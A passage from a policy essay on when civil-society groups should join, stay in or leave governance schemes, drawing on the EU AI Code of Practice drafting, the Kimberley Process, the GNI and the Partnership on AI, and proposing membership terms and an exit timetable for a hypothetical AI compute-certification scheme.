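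Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described a much more restricted process. Participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. Developers had separate workshops with the experts in charge, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The sources said the organisers never shared the minutes with other participants, despite committing to do so. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

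Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied the charge of privileged access, telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. The claim of equal opportunities is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers, which the European Commission (2025) itself mentioned when it published the third draft. Questioning developers separately made practical sense, because only they could explain how they would carry out some of the measures, but it did not justify withholding the minutes.

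The companies could also do more damage by leaving than any civil-society group could, because the code needed their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials measured the code's success by how many big companies signed, which let the companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. They also say that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting.

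Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, left the European AI Code of Practice negotiations on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* quotes RSF's complaint about "the tech industry’s overwhelming influence in the process". In *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, De La Feld (2025) reports that RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft contained no concrete measure against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, and that RSF would not play the useful idiot.

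### The case for staying

When Global Witness left, Eli Izhakoff, then president of the World Diamond Council, replied that a group "cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". The Council also argued that the scheme could enforce its rules, because it had delayed legal exports from Marange for about two years. That delay was an achievement, and pressure from campaigners inside the scheme probably contributed to it. But Izhakoff's claim is too strong, because Global Witness promised to keep working with the Coalition, and a group can publish investigations without being a member of the scheme.

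The groups that remained gained some allies. IPIS reports that in 2018 the Coalition, the diamond industry and Canada proposed a definition of conflict diamonds that would include forced labour and widespread violence. Other governments strongly resisted it. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) reports that the Coalition's wording on "systematic or widespread violence" came close to consensus in 2025, after more than eight years of pressure. The definition did not change in either 2018 or 2025.

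Staying also let the Coalition report what happened in meetings, as when it disputed the diamond industry's account of the 2025 vetoes. It also disclosed that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit. An outside group would have found both much harder. This benefit depends on being free to speak, and the Coalition warned that some participants were trying to reduce its role in oversight.

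The EU code gives the best case for staying in the process. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video and technology, criticised the third draft but stayed. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it called the final version "more balanced" than earlier drafts and welcomed a broader definition of systemic risk that included threats to democracy and human rights. It still thought the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of fundamental rights, and it wanted stronger requirements for outside evaluation.

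That judgement compares the final code with the drafts, which is a generous test. If a third draft removes a protection and the final text restores half of it, participants may feel they have won something. It is better to compare the final code with the law's requirements or with the group's aims when it joined. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is also fairly positive about the process, although it reports complaints that the speed and technical difficulty kept people out. It suggests the AI Office publish a review of what went wrong, including which meetings should have been open.

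One participant in the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let officials claim civil society's approval, but leaving might let the minimum protections fall further. Both can be true, but a group can reduce the first risk by publishing its objections and refusing to let the organisers list it as a supporter.

### What changed after each exit

| Departure | Time inside | What happened afterwards | Evidence that the exit caused it |
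|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, 2011 | About nine years | The definition still covers only rebel movements; the scheme now has a secretariat | None; the groups that stayed had also demanded a secretariat |
| EFF, 2013 | Five years | The GNI called for US surveillance reform six weeks later | Weak; it had already pressed governments for disclosure in September |
| Access Now, 2020 | About one year | The Partnership defended its pace and its neutrality on facial recognition | No change to explain |
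| RSF, 2025 | Under a year | The final code covered broader risks to society | Weak; members of parliament and other groups had demanded this too |

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) signed an open letter to the leaders of Congress supporting the USA FREEDOM Act, according to its *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013). Many companies and campaign groups, all under pressure from the leaks, signed the same letter. The GNI might well have signed even if EFF had stayed.

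In the EU case, the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission on 25 March, a week before RSF left, to protest that the draft made several risks to rights and democracy optional to consider. WITNESS and others had made similar objections that month. RSF's exit may have added to the pressure, but nothing singles it out as the cause of the later improvements, and not everything improved. According to the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), a Commission presentation in early July alarmed authors and civil-rights groups because it implied that the code would lose its public transparency provisions.

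Four cases are too few to show that leaving never works, and in all four the scheme could continue without the groups involved. But they suggest that a group should not count on its resignation to produce reform. The more dependable benefits of leaving are that the group's name no longer supports a claim it doubts and its staff can do other work.

### Conditions for joining a compute scheme

A group should settle five matters before it lends its name.

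| Condition | Minimum to ask for | Warning from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | A person the group chooses can read the verifier's full findings | Members of the GNI could not learn about secret orders |
| Right to publish dissent | The scheme can remove defined secrets but not the conclusion | The Partnership on AI rarely said who had contributed to its papers |
| A say over suspension | No one can restore a suspended certificate without civil-society votes | Kimberley's observers could not stop the Marange deal |
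| Independent funding | The group loses no essential income if it leaves | A few people had to follow the whole EU process |
| Adequate scope | The certificate covers something the group cares about and states its limits | Access Now wanted a ban that the Partnership would not support |

A civil-society group first needs access to the findings and the right to dissent publicly. Without access, it cannot tell whether a certificate is justified, and if it cannot publish its doubts, its access is of little use to the public. Interpreting the findings also takes technical skill, so a human-rights group may need an adviser, perhaps shared with other groups, who can tell whether an unexplained 2% of chip-hours is harmless or enough for a large training run.

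If the scheme pays civil-society groups nothing, only wealthy ones can take part. If it pays a large share of a group's budget, leaving could mean dismissing staff, and the companies will know that. The scheme could pay each group for two years in advance from the common fund, let it keep the money if it leaves, and limit the payment to perhaps 10% of the group's yearly income.

A group can also judge whether a scheme is serious by its budget. Re-running 100 short segments of the imagined 50,000-chip run would take 120,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $360,000, more than a third of the GNI's yearly budget. A compute scheme with a similar budget could check little more than paperwork, so a group should be wary of it.

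Whether a scheme's scope is broad enough depends partly on the group's purpose. A group that fears secret training runs has good reason to join a scheme that counts chips, but a group that mainly opposes facial recognition does not, because a compute certificate does not cover how customers use a model. Such a group could decline to join, as European Digital Rights did with the GNI, without calling the scheme a fraud.

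### Steps short of leaving

A group that is unhappy with a scheme can do several things short of resigning. The mildest is to publish a dissent while remaining a member, as the Kimberley coalition did in 2025. It did so again on 4 December 2026, when it criticised disproportionate force against people who dig for diamonds by hand, according to IDEX Online. A group can also refuse to sign a particular report or take its name off a single certificate.

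Complaints to an outside authority are stronger because the scheme does not control the outcome. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that in June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about consultants who had helped run the drafting of the code. The group's investigation had found that the lead consultancy, Wavestone, had done work for Microsoft. Sources said the consultants also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. An expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict, so an independent ruling would be useful.

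At the request of a member of the European Parliament, the European Ombudsman has also opened an inquiry into whether the code wrongly exempts some developers from keeping information on energy use. Verifiers can use energy records to check a developer's compute total. A private scheme has no ombudsman, so its founding contract would need to name an outside body to handle complaints.

A walkout or boycott has force only if the remaining members cannot act without the people who leave. On the 12-member board from the earlier voting example, requiring two votes from each group for every decision would give a civil-society boycott that force, but the boycott would also stop the board from punishing a developer. The two-vote rule should therefore apply only to issuing certificates and lifting suspensions, which the companies want, while a simple majority should be enough to impose a penalty.

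Hirschman treated a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because the people who leave promise to come back if the organisation changes. A civil-society group can do the same by temporarily suspending its membership. The suspension needs an end date, or the scheme's other members may get used to working without the group.

### One offer, with dates

Imagine six developers launch a scheme in January 2027 to certify declared training runs above 10^26 FLOP. They offer a board seat to a digital-rights group with eight staff and a yearly income of $1.2 million. The group would see only the public reports, and it would need the board's approval to publish a dissent. The scheme's staff would automatically suspend a certificate if a developer left more than 2% of its chip-hours unexplained, but seven of the 12 board members could vote to restore it. The group would receive $200,000 a year, in monthly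 payments that would end if it left.

The group should refuse those terms and propose others. The automatic suspension is good, but four companies and three governments could lift it without any civil-society votes, so the group should ask that lifting it require at least two. The payment is a sixth of the group's income. It should be reduced to $120,000 and paid in advance. The group also needs to be able to read the full findings at the verifier's office. It could accept a rule that gives developers 14 days to ask for the removal of specific technical details from a dissent and has an independent lawyer decide disputes.

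The certificate should also state that it does not cover undeclared runs or the safety of the model. If the reported total leaves out reinforcement learning, the certificate should state that as well.

Suppose the developers accept everything except the rule on lifting suspensions, which they promise to put to a vote within a year. The group can reasonably join, but it should publish the following timetable on the day it does:

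| Date | What must have happened | What the group does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Its representative has read the full findings of a first audit | Publishes a protest and removes its name from the scheme's publicity |
| 31 December 2027 | The scheme has published each developer's share of unexplained chip-hours | Stops attending for three months |
| 31 January 2028 | The board has adopted the rule on lifting suspensions | Gives notice that it will leave |
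| 30 June 2028 | The group's own board has voted to renew | Its membership ends |

After the last date, a group leaves the scheme unless it votes to stay. Partnership Africa Canada stayed past its deadline because it could do so without making a new decision. A group's staff may also come to value their contacts inside the scheme, so the vote should be held among people who don't attend the scheme's meetings.

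A civil-society group should leave the certification scheme at once if the scheme blocks a dissent or knowingly issues a certificate against the verifier's findings. If a developer advertises the certificate as proof that its model is safe, the group should first demand a public correction within, say, ten days, because the scheme may not be at fault.

Suppose five developers publish their unexplained shares by December 2027, and the sixth says a government order prevents it from doing so. Leaving the whole scheme would punish the five that complied. The group should instead ask the scheme to limit the sixth developer's certificates to individual runs that the verifier could check. If the scheme later makes a claim about all of that developer's compute, the group is in the same position as EFF in 2013 and should immediately withdraw its name from the claim.

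The drawback of a published timetable is that the scheme can do the minimum by each date, and the group looks weak if it relents. The timetable would be stronger if the other three civil-society members adopted the same dates, since losing all four would hurt the developers far more than losing one. If all four gave up membership, one could stay as an observer, without lending its name to the certificates, and report what it is free to report, while the others campaign from outside.

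A group that leaves should state what would bring it back and choose terms that the scheme itself can meet. For the digital-rights group, those terms could be two civil-society votes for lifting a suspension and one full audit that its representative has read.
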